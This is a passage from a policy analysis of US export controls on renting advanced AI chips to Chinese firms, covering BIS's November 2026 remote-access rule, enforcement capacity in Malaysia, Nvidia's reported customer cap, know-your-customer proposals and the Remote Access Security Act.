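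Providers may not avoid US export controls by buying chips from a designer outside the United States, because the EAR also cover some goods that foreign factories make with US technology or software. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of this provision for advanced chips when it rescinded the AI diffusion rule, so the EAR can apply to a chip designed in Japan and made in Taiwan.

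Other governments have long disputed this kind of jurisdiction. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European subsidiaries and licensees of US companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community objected that goods have no nationality, and a court in The Hague ordered one Dutch subsidiary to deliver. The administration lifted the restrictions that November, after talks with its allies. Malaysia could make the same legal argument, but its courts cannot order Nvidia to sell to Malaysian data centers, which depend on the company for future chips.

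### Fines and prison sentences

BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from buying or dealing in anything subject to the EAR.

For a large cluster, the maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction. If H100s are worth $25,000 each, the maximum for transferring 1,000 of them is $50 million. It is less clear how to value a transfer in which the provider keeps the chips and only changes their use. If BIS counted a year's rent at $2 per chip per hour, the maximum for the same 1,000 chips would be about $35 million.

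BIS has announced no fine against a compute provider for giving a Chinese company remote access, which is unsurprising because most such rentals were lawful until November 2026. The big cases have involved hardware. Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million over hard drives it sold to Huawei. In 2026, US prosecutors charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers into China, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026).

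The closest precedent for customer identification is Microsoft's April 2023 settlement with BIS and the Treasury. The company agreed to pay about $3.3 million over software and services that reached sanctioned customers, many of them in Russia and Crimea. Microsoft sold through resellers and often lacked complete information about the final customers, and its screening missed some names in Cyrillic. A cloud provider that sells through resellers could easily make the same mistakes, but Microsoft is an American company that cannot ignore a US penalty.

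A Malaysian provider with no US assets might be able to ignore a US fine, because courts generally do not collect another country's fines. Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and Malaysia's export law covers goods that leave or pass through the country, not remote use of servers. Prosecutors would have a better case for extradition if the provider had also forged documents, because fraud is a crime almost everywhere. An executive under US indictment could also be arrested while traveling. Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at the United States' request in 2018, and she spent nearly three years there fighting extradition.

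### Losing the supply of chips

Cutting off a provider's supply is easier than collecting a fine, because BIS can order American companies to stop selling to it. BIS can add a company to the Entity List without proving a violation. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) explains that the decision belongs to a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee adds companies by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove them.

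The penalty can begin before any official decision. In *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026), a Malaysian investment banker says that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you." That makes the threat effective, but a provider can also lose its financing over an investigation that finds no wrongdoing.

The threat of losing access to chips is weakest against a company that exists to run one cluster. If a provider has installed 1,000 H100s for a five-year contract and plans to close afterwards, it may not care whether it can buy more, but it would still need spare parts. Meta's published fault rates for training Llama 3.1 405B imply about 60 chip faults a year in a cluster of 1,000. Not every fault requires a new chip, but a cluster with no legal source of parts or repairs will gradually lose capacity. A tenant that needs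 only a few months to train a model might accept that loss.

### Nvidia's 51 percent condition

Chip suppliers can set their own conditions and refuse a sale without evidence of wrongdoing. In early November 2026, two weeks before BIS issued the remote-access rule, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told data-center partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies. Stan reports that the condition applied only to new contracts and that Nvidia communicated it verbally. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same report, adds that the condition covered customers worldwide and that Nvidia's sales and regional teams enforced it.

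A provider still has to identify its customers to calculate this share, and Teoh reports that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to supply some know-your-customer information. But a provider could measure its "services" by revenue, chips or hours of use, and each measure could give a different share. It also has to decide which customers are Chinese, and Nvidia has published no test for that.

The cap limits how much a provider depends on Chinese customers, which is a poor measure of the risk from any one of them. A provider with 10,000 H100s could stay within the cap while renting 4,900 to a single Beijing developer, more than six times the § 744.24 threshold. A provider with 100 H100s would exceed the cap by renting 60 to Chinese universities, even though § 744.24 requires no licence for that.

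The cap still has some merit. A provider that earns most of its income elsewhere can afford to turn away a suspicious Chinese order, whereas one that depends on a single Chinese client may have to close if it loses that client. Nvidia can also check a share of revenue against a company's accounts without tracing the owners of every tenant.

### Sellers that refuse any Chinese tenants

After the remote-access rule took effect, some sellers went further. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report of 26 November that companies selling Nvidia chips had told compute providers they would not supply chips if any of the resulting capacity would go to Chinese companies. CNBC relied on two people familiar with the matter, so it is hard to know how many sellers have adopted this condition.

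The three approaches treat the same tenants quite differently:

| Tenant | § 744.24 | Nvidia's reported cap | Sellers' reported refusal, for new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing developer renting 1,000 H100s | The provider needs a licence | Allowed if Chinese business stays below half | No sale |
| Chinese university renting eight H100s | No licence needed if total D:5 use stays below the threshold | Allowed if Chinese business stays below half | No sale |
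| Chinese shopping site renting 5,000 H100s only for recommendations | Exempt, with reporting | Allowed if Chinese business stays below half | No sale |
| Singapore company secretly acting for a Beijing developer, 1,000 H100s | The provider needs a licence if it has knowledge of the client | Counts as non-Chinese until someone finds out | The sale goes ahead until someone finds out |

The refusal is easy for a seller to apply and probably rational. A seller makes little extra money from letting its customer serve a Chinese university, and it could face an investigation if the university turns out to be working for someone else. But the refusal hurts the university, which BIS chose not to restrict, as well as companies that BIS might have licensed. If sellers refuse to supply chips for any Chinese tenant, BIS's promise to review applications case by case is of little use to a provider that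 needs new hardware.

A blanket refusal also gives small, lawful tenants a reason to lie. A Chinese start-up that wants eight H100s can normally tell its provider where it is headquartered, because the order is too small to need a licence. If the provider would refuse it for saying so, the start-up may rent through a friend's company in Singapore instead. The provider's files become less accurate, and the few large tenants BIS is looking for become harder to distinguish from the many small ones.

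Chinese companies seem to be having trouble finding suppliers. Stan reports that thousands of Nvidia B300 chips have gone on sale since the rule took effect, many originally meant for data centers serving Chinese companies, and that B300 rental prices have fallen by about 7 percent in a month. Asian data centers are looking for American customers instead. Lower prices help tenants outside China, but they do not show how much of the lost demand came from customers BIS meant to restrict. New supply could also explain part of the fall.

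### How many data centers BIS can watch

BIS had fewer than 600 employees in 2025, including the staff who write rules and process licence applications. About a dozen export control officers were stationed abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia from Singapore. Congress raised BIS's budget from $191 million to about $235 million for fiscal 2026, which is less than a tenth of the $2.5 billion that the hardware in Aolani's planned ByteDance deployment would have cost.

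BIS completed about 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal 2023, a record at the time. These are visits to confirm that a buyer is genuine or that goods are where they should be, and they cover everything BIS controls, from aircraft parts to chemicals.

Malaysia has 117 approved data center projects. If an officer needed two working days to inspect each one and write a report, one round of visits would take 234 working days, nearly a full working year. That would leave the officer little time to visit sites in Indonesia and Thailand or to check other goods.

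That comparison is somewhat unfair to BIS. Some of the 117 projects are unfinished, and many will never contain a controlled chip. BIS also sends agents from the United States for short visits, and it can decide where to send them by studying sales records demanded from American suppliers. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, a month before they inspected the company.

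Sales records are less useful for finding tenants. Industry sources told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. Much of this must be ordinary cloud computing. But if only a tenth of the capacity serving China ran AI chips, that would be 70 megawatts, enough for about 44,000 H100s including cooling. Split into clusters just above the § 744.24 threshold, those chips would make up about 58 deployments in Malaysia alone, each needing a licence.

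Processing those licences will also take staff. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of export licence applications were stuck at BIS because of turmoil in the agency. Delays could make an honest provider miss the February deadline for existing services.

### What an inspector can verify

An officer who visits a data center can establish quite a lot about the hardware. Suppose BIS has sales records for 125 servers containing 1,000 H100s, and a tenth of the servers have disappeared. If the officer picks 22 serial numbers at random and asks to see those machines, the chance of finding at least one missing is roughly

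1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90, or 90 percent.

This works well against smuggling, as does checking the site's power supply, because the provider has to show something physical.

Remotely rented servers look the same whether the tenant is a Malaysian bank or a developer in Beijing. To identify the tenant, an officer has to ask for documents, such as contracts, invoices, login records and the provider's list of which tenant has which machines.

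Comparing these documents with the hardware is probably the most useful check an officer can make on remote users. If 1,000 chips are drawing full power and the invoices account for 600, somebody is using the other 400, and the provider should be able to say who. The comparison won't identify the actual user if every chip is invoiced but one of the customers is a reseller or a front. The officer also sees how chips are allocated only on the day of the visit, and a provider can reassign a cluster overnight. It would help if each BIS licence required the provider to keep allocation records, so that the officer could check how chips were allocated between visits.

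BIS also needs the host government's cooperation to enter a site. Since October 2022, its policy has been to put a company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to that company harder, if the host government has prevented a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, BIS may move the company to the Entity List. A data center operator can lose its supply of chips because its government blocked a check, which gives the operator a reason to lobby the government to allow it.

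### What Malaysia and Singapore do themselves

According to Teoh, Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not require data centers to disclose their end users. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for US AI chips to leave the country. The permit is a measure against smuggling and does not affect a Chinese company that uses chips in Johor over the internet.

On 10 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence and no foreign authority had made a formal request. Three days later, his ministry said it was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country, and that its visits to data centers where the subsidiary was a tenant did not clear anyone of wrongdoing.

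After BIS issued the remote-access rule, Johari said that Malaysian operators should comply with it (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they apply to data centers that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). His request is fair because BIS's wording leaves it unclear whether a provider should add together the use of unrelated Chinese tenants.

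Malaysia has since told operators across the 117 projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with the seven companies that BIS listed in connection with Megaspeed's case, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). This goes further than the US listing, which does not by itself forbid renting to the companies. Malaysia is also better placed than the United States to enforce such an instruction, because it has inspectors in the country and approves new data center projects.

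On 1 December, Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the US rules without knowing who was importing the chips, and asked Washington for a list. His complaint is partly justified, because customs declarations usually put AI servers in the same category as other computers, whereas Nvidia and its vendors know whom they sold to. BIS will also learn the names of many new importers from licence applications. But Malaysia could require importers to register their chips and has chosen not to. A list of importers would identify the providers but not their tenants, so Malaysia would still need a disclosure rule to find the remote users.

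In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors used the country's fraud laws to charge three men with deceiving server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. Lying to a supplier can be a crime in Singapore even if the supplier is asking because of an American export restriction. The same approach could work against a tenant that lies to a provider about its client. It would not work against a provider and tenant that agree to keep the client's name out of the contract, because neither has deceived the other.

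Malaysia shares Singapore's complaint about a lack of information from Washington. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said his government had received no formal request about Megaspeed from either Singapore or the United States. US investigators may fear leaks, but local police are unlikely to find chips or tenants without names to start from.

### Pressure on host countries

In the remote-access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that the Commerce Department would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". The possible consequences it listed were import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. Import restrictions would need a separate legal basis, because the EAR regulate only exports.

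BIS's summary of its rule does not explain what counts as tolerating evasion. A country might qualify by ignoring smugglers, refusing inspections, or merely having no law that requires data centers to identify their users. Malaysia had no such law when BIS issued the rule, but neither did most countries, and the United States has never brought its own 2024 proposal for cloud customer identification into force. The United States would have a stronger case for asking Malaysia to adopt a disclosure requirement if American cloud providers were subject to one.

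Malaysia has a lot to lose, because data centers accounted for RM95.8 billion, or 43.9 percent, of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026, according to Teoh. Bankers said in mid-November that about half of the financing deals for new data centers had stalled and might stay stalled for up to six months. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that shares in MN Holdings, a construction and engineering company, fell by as much as 19 percent on 17 November. Some of this damage came from the Megaspeed scandal and some from uncertainty about the rule, so it does not measure the economic effect of customer checks.

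Anwar has promised to enforce export laws but rejects conditions that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia. The two positions are compatible with § 744.24, which does not prohibit D:5 companies from owning a factory or a data center. They are harder to reconcile with sellers' reported demand that no new chips serve Chinese tenants. Under that condition, Malaysia would lose business that neither its own law nor the American rule forbids.

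Local providers also object to their US competitors' exemption from the destination licence. BIS can justify the exemption on enforcement grounds, since it can subpoena and fine an American parent company. But a Malaysian provider has to wait longer for the same chips, however carefully it checks its customers.

### Privacy law and Chinese counter-measures

A provider may also break another country's law by collecting the information BIS wants. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) warns that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit companies from obtaining ownership data. The warning was about the suspended Affiliates Rule, but a provider doing due diligence for § 744.24 needs much of the same data.

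In most cases, a provider can check its customers and still comply with the GDPR. The regulation protects information about individuals, so a provider can ask where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters without collecting any personal data. The names of beneficial owners and the network addresses of engineers usually are personal data. A European provider cannot justify collecting them by citing a US legal obligation, because the GDPR recognizes only obligations under EU or member-state law. It can argue that it has a legitimate interest in keeping its chip supply, but then it must collect only what it needs and weigh that interest against the individuals' rights. Giving the data to BIS is harder to justify than collecting it.

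Chinese law is a greater risk for providers with business in China. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 bars organizations from implementing or helping to implement foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or companies, and a company that is harmed can sue in a Chinese court. Other Chinese laws forbid giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. A tenant in Beijing could cite these laws when refusing to provide its shareholder records, whether or not they apply.

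A Chinese court judgment may be as hard to enforce as an American fine against a Malaysian provider with no staff or assets in China. A large cloud company with an office in Shanghai is more exposed, because it can face a penalty in the United States if it serves the tenant without a licence and a lawsuit in China if it refuses. Applying for the licence is the safest course because the provider can then tell the tenant that BIS made the decision, but the application requires information that the tenant may withhold.

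China has threatened counter-measures over the remote-access rule, according to Stan. When reporters asked about Nvidia's cap earlier in November, the foreign ministry called for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for companies from all countries. A provider can more easily answer a charge of discrimination if it asks every large customer the same ownership questions and refuses only those for which it cannot get a required licence. A provider that has agreed to accept no Chinese tenants cannot make that argument.

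## What identification achieves without a licence requirement

A provider that has identified a tenant can sign the contract, ask more questions, refuse the order or report it to the authorities. Unless the law requires a licence, which BIS would grant or deny, the provider decides whether the rental goes ahead, and it makes money by accepting the order. Indosat knew that INF Tech was a Shanghai company and rented it 2,304 chips, which was legal at the time.

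Identification by itself therefore stops very little of the computing that chip controls are meant to prevent. The government can still use it to learn who is renting chips and how many, and a licence requirement for particular tenants cannot work without it.

### Three regimes for the same tenant

Suppose the provider in Johor has learned that the client behind its order for 1,000 H100s is an AI developer in Beijing. What happens next depends on the legal regime:

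| | Identification only | Identification and reporting | Identification and a licence requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider must do | Verify the client and keep a file | Also report the order to the government | Also wait for a licence |
| What the government learns | Nothing, unless it asks for the file | The client's name and the size of the order | The same, before the client gets any computing power |
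| Who can stop the rental | The provider | The provider, or the government if it has some other power | BIS |
| Penalty for serving the client anyway | None | None, if the provider reported the order | Fines, prosecution or loss of chip supplies |

The United States has never applied either of the weaker regimes to cloud companies. BIS never finalized its 2024 proposal, which combined the two, and the November 2026 rule introduced a licence requirement instead.

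A report is useful only if the government can act on it. BIS might put the tenant or the provider on the Entity List, attach conditions to the provider's next chip licence, or ask whether the work is for military intelligence. These steps take time. BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after US officials inspected the company, long enough for a tenant to train a model and download it.

### A simple model

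Call computing "restricted use" if BIS would refuse to license it, given the chance. The share of restricted use that a regime stops is roughly

share stopped = share of providers covered × share of users correctly identified × share of identified users acted on

The figures below are invented. They keep coverage and identification the same and change only what happens after identification.

| Regime | Providers covered | Users identified | Identified users acted on | Restricted use stopped |
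|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification only | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Identification and reporting | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 17% |
| Identification and a licence requirement | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 50% |

Without a licence requirement, even perfect identification would raise the share of restricted use stopped only from 6 to 8 percent, because the providers would still serve nine out of ten of the restricted users they found. With a licence requirement, each extra ten percentage points of users identified stops another 7 percent of restricted use, compared with less than 1 percent without one.

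The model assumes that restricted users are spread across providers in proportion to the providers' size, that they don't move to a provider outside the rules, and that they are equally easy to identify under every regime. The last assumption is the weakest, because a tenant that needs a licence has a reason to hide. If the licence requirement cut the share identified from 0.7 to 0.4, the regime would stop 29 percent of restricted use instead of 50 percent. If half of the tenants it stopped then found a provider outside the rules, the figure would fall to 14 percent, still more than twice the 6 percent for identification alone.

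The figure of 0.1 for voluntary action is also uncertain. In the four large rentals that reporters have documented, no provider is known to have turned its Chinese client away, which suggests a lower number, but quiet refusals do not make the news. The model also leaves out the cost to lawful tenants who wait for a licence or lose a contract because of a mistaken match.

### The case for identifying customers first

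Egan and Heim (2023) made the fullest argument for starting with identification in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They proposed that the US government require compute providers to verify their largest customers and report the risky ones. They suggested setting the initial threshold at the amount of computation used to train models such as GPT-4. Warning signs would include close ties to a country of concern, an unclear source of funds, and a request for far more computing power than leading models need.

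That December, Heim and Egan (2023) adapted the plan for BIS, which had asked for comments on cloud access to controlled chips. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* supported the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's executive order. Heim and Egan calculated that a developer would need at least 48,000 H100s to reach it in 60 days, at a cost of at least $350 million.

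A tenant can avoid the November 2026 threshold, which limits speed, by running a smaller cluster for longer, but this does not work against a threshold based on total operations. Providers already record chip-hours for billing, so they can calculate the total without looking at a customer's data. However, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations was very high. INF Tech's cluster would have to train continuously for about 18 months to reach it.

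Heim and Egan's strongest argument is that identification would give the government visibility into cloud use. They recommended that the Commerce Department collect figures from US providers every six months on how much computing power customers in each region had contracted. If it had done so, nobody would have to guess how much Chinese companies rent from US clouds. A sudden rise in small orders from one country might also show that developers were splitting up large ones. However, regional totals would not reveal a Beijing developer renting through a Singapore company unless the provider had already traced the client.

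The same records could help BIS add companies to the Entity List. BIS must first know that a company exists and have a reason to list it, and a provider often knows both long before the government does.

Egan and Heim also argued that regulators can limit cloud access more precisely than chip exports. A provider can measure a tenant's use and cut it off at any time, whereas an exporter cannot recall a chip. Egan and Heim therefore advised against a ban on all Chinese customers. Under their proposal, BIS would restrict large-scale access for companies on the Entity List and could extend the limits to others once the risks became significant. The two expected US developers to build the next generation of models first, which would give the US government time to see the dangers.

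A provider can switch off a cluster, but it cannot retrieve a model that the tenant has already downloaded. Cutting off access is therefore much more useful against a company that needs chips every day to run a service than against one that needs them for a single training run.

The US government also seems to have decided that the risks are now significant. According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a licence to export two of its models, relying on controls against military-intelligence use. If access to a US model can justify a licence requirement, Egan and Heim's condition for restricting more than listed companies has arguably been met.

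A proposed technique called private set intersection could help catch a developer that splits its order between competing providers to stay under the licence threshold. Two providers could compare encrypted customer lists and learn only which customers appear on both. This would work only if the developer used the same name or registration number with both providers, but it would make the easiest form of splitting risky.

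*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a later paper, proposed a wider role for providers, in which they would keep records, verify what customers do, secure AI systems and help enforce rules against violators. Providers can do the last of these only if there is a rule to enforce.

### Reporting without penalties

Egan and Heim proposed combining identification with a licence requirement for companies on the Entity List, rather than relying on identification alone. Their account of how banks came to check customers shows why voluntary checks are weak. US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Evasion by customers also rose sharply, and some split their deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit,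 a practice that Congress later made a crime.

The penalty was for failing to report, so it is good evidence that a reporting regime for cloud companies would need fines, but not that reports stop the activity they describe. A bank that reports a suspicious customer may often keep the account open, and a provider that reported the Beijing developer could likewise continue the contract.

Some commenters have objected to the cost of bank-style checks. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that financial-crime compliance cost institutions in the United States and Canada $56.7 billion in 2022. They argue that a cloud scheme would cost much less because it would apply only to a few very large customers, whereas banks check everyone. This argument held for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but is weaker for one of 758 H100s, though a provider would still be checking a small fraction of its customers.

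### The case against restricting rental

Some supporters of better identification have opposed any limit on renting chips to Chinese companies. In its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) advised BIS not to restrict US companies' cloud services for Chinese customers. CSET considered the problem small as long as the chips available in China were not far behind the best foreign ones. It also expected a restriction to drive customers to foreign providers, encourage China to make its own chips, and reduce what Washington knew about Chinese AI development.

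The judgement about size is now out of date. CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* itself warned that renting abroad might become common if export controls widened the gap in chip performance, and renting has since become common. IAPS calculates that 670,000 rented H100-equivalents would increase China's supply of advanced computing power by about 60 percent. With ChinaTalk's larger estimate of China's total, the increase would be closer to 30 percent, which is still substantial.

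The argument about Chinese chips is harder to dismiss. Tan points out that the cost of vetting users may lead foreign data centers to buy Chinese chips instead of American ones, and that US technical standards could lose ground too. For now, Chinese chip makers have little to sell abroad because they cannot meet demand at home, but the shortage may not last. Chan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* that Alibaba introduced a new AI chip in September and that its capital spending rose 60 percent in the July-September quarter.

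Bargaining power can be an argument for or against restricting rental. Tan warns that Washington can use cloud controls against China only once, and that using them early gives up leverage for a small gain. Tan also describes the opposite view, that a Chinese company with unlimited remote access to the best chips has little reason to want an H200, so restricting rental makes every chip licence worth more in negotiations. BIS has chosen case-by-case review, which weakens the "only once" argument because the agency can approve more or fewer licences as talks proceed. But if Chinese companies respond by planning for a future without American chips, BIS cannot undo that decision.

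China can also retaliate. It answered the Affiliates Rule in 2025 with broad export restrictions on rare earths, although Tan notes that US tariffs were also a cause. China makes 93 percent of the world's rare earth magnets, which the US defense industry needs. Identification alone would be less likely to provoke such a response because it takes nothing away from Chinese companies.

US intelligence agencies might also lose information if Chinese developers stopped using American clouds. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the agencies to collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so they may learn something about the work of a Chinese developer that rents from one. This is a reason to prefer American providers to Malaysian ones, but it is not a reason to leave all rentals unrestricted, since most of the known Chinese rentals are in Southeast Asia.

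Supporters of restrictions reply that nobody can separate commercial customers from military ones in advance. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) made this argument in a February letter to the Senate with three allies. It cited a CSET analysis of thousands of AI contracts with the Chinese military, in which nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership ties. A provider that checked such a company's shareholders would find no warning sign. The statistic doesn't measure the value of the suppliers' work or their use of rented chips, but it does support a test based on where a customer is headquartered over one that depends on finding a military owner.

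### The Remote Access Security Act

The November 2026 rule controls chips that move or change use abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control the rental itself. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate has its own version, which Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced in December 2025. The two differ considerably:

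| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Anything subject to the EAR | Items on BIS's control list |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Services | Any network connection, including cloud services | Rented infrastructure only |

The House definition, as quoted by Baker McKenzie, covers access only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The firm concludes that some cloud services may therefore fall outside the controls. The Senate sponsors also want BIS to judge the risk. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, lists uses that concern the sponsors, including surveillance that violates human rights,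 offensive cyber operations, and training models that could enable weapons of mass destruction.

IAPS supports the bill but considers the Senate's definition of a cloud service too narrow. The definition covers infrastructure as a service but leaves out platform as a service, in which the provider also manages the operating system and the tools for training a model. A Beijing developer could therefore avoid the bill's requirements by using a platform service to train the same model on the same chips. IAPS recommends extending the bill to platforms while keeping it limited to items on the control list.

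This criticism is convincing. The Senate text would also leave out the services that are easiest to check, since a provider that manages the training software can see much more than one that rents out bare-metal servers.

The House text has the opposite problem, because it seems to cover software as a service, which includes using a finished AI model over the internet. BIS could then require licences for access to American models and to ordinary online software. IAPS notes that the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic left it unclear whether existing law covers access to models, and suggests that Congress could use the bill to set out what BIS may and may not do. That would be better than leaving BIS to stretch its military-intelligence rules, but it is a much bigger decision than closing a gap in chip controls.

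The Senate had not passed the bill by early December. In July, the law firm Freshfields saw "a meaningful chance" that it would become law, perhaps as part of the annual defense bill (*Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). In *No Red Flags*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) said on 4 December that they still expected it to become law. But the House and Senate would have to agree on one text, and the bill will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to start again, as they did after the 2024 version stalled.

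### What the bill would add to the November rule

The most important addition would be coverage of chips inside the United States, which § 744.24 does not reach. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build their own data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Under either version of the bill, BIS could require a licence for an engineer in Beijing to use chips in Virginia remotely.

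The developer might still get around this through a subsidiary. If it sets up a company in Delaware whose staff work in California, the user is an American company on American soil. The House text covers access by a "foreign person", and the Senate text, in IAPS's summary, mentions where a company has its headquarters but not its ultimate parent. BIS might argue that the parent in Beijing is the real user. It would be simpler for Congress to write the ultimate parent into the bill, since BIS already uses that test for chip shipments.

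The bill would also fill some gaps abroad. Power over access would let BIS directly license services that began before the rule, instead of threatening the provider's future chip supply. BIS could also set one threshold for everything a tenant rents, wherever it rents, instead of a separate one for each group of linked data centers. Enforcing a single threshold would depend on providers comparing customers or reporting them to BIS.

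All of this would depend on BIS using its authority. Freshfields stress that the bill leaves BIS to write the rules, including which chips and countries they cover. They add that a violation would require at least negligence about whether someone is using the item remotely. A cloud provider would almost certainly know that. BIS's rules would determine whether the provider must also know who the user is, and how thoroughly it must check.

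So the bill would increase the model's third factor, the share of identified users acted on, for rentals in the United States. It would not directly increase the second factor. A provider in Virginia that has only a Singapore company's name would have the same difficulty as the provider in Johor.

### How companies and lenders have reacted

Chinese companies acted as though a licence requirement mattered before BIS issued one. On 12 November, a week before the rule, Reuters reported that they were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad in case Washington tightened its restrictions (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026)). One large Chinese cloud company was discussing whether to lock in overseas capacity, and others had approached data-center operators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).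 The companies feared that the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive would help the Remote Access Security Act pass.

The report relies on three unnamed people and gives no figure for how much the companies reserved. But there is no sign of a similar rush in January 2024, when BIS proposed only to identify cloud customers and collect reports. The November reservations may not have helped much, because a large deployment that began before the rule still needs a licence by 17 February.

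Since the rule took effect, the clearest change has been among lenders. Some now ask borrowers to prove that they have US export licences before they can draw money to buy advanced chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). A licence is easy for a bank to ask for because the borrower either has one or does not. Judging whether a provider has investigated its tenants properly would take the bank much more work. Banks therefore have a reason to enforce the licence requirement, even though BIS does not supervise them.

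Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, describes a Bloomberg report of 25 November about four loans worth $7.8 billion that faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), a Chinese financial summary, gives the details:

- Bridge Data Centres, which belongs to the investment firm Bain Capital, was seeking $6.6 billion, and lenders postponed their review.
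- Digital Halo lost one bank from a $372 million loan.
- Aolani, which planned the large ByteDance cluster in Malaysia, faced more questions about a $480 million loan.
- A private fund withdrew its support for a $300 million loan to a data center in Thailand.

One borrower accounts for about 85 percent of the total, so the figure is a poor measure of how many projects are in trouble. Bloomberg had not reported that any of the four deals was cancelled. DayOne, ByteDance's largest data-center supplier, has suspended its plan to sell shares in the United States.

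SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. The summary does not give separate figures for delays and cancellations. The difference matters because a contract that resumes in March with a licence is a success for the provider and perhaps for BIS, but both have failed if the contract moves to an unlicensed provider. Alibaba has warned that the rule could affect some of its data-center plans abroad, but told investors it was still assessing the effects, according to Chan.

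These reactions are much larger than anything that followed BIS's 2024 proposal or its warnings to data centers in May 2025. But they can't be attributed to the licensing of Chinese tenants alone, because the rule's five-country requirement took effect at the same time. The Megaspeed scandal had also frightened banks before BIS acted, and some chip sellers have reportedly refused any buyer with Chinese tenants. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in Chosun Biz, a Korean business newspaper, that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. A project in Malaysia might therefore be waiting for chips even if all its tenants are Malaysian.

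### Smuggling as an alternative to renting

A company that can no longer rent chips may try to smuggle them. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have already reached China. Allowing for cooling and other equipment, that is enough power for about 940,000 H100s, which is close to the Institute for Progress's estimate of Chinese remote access by the end of 2026.

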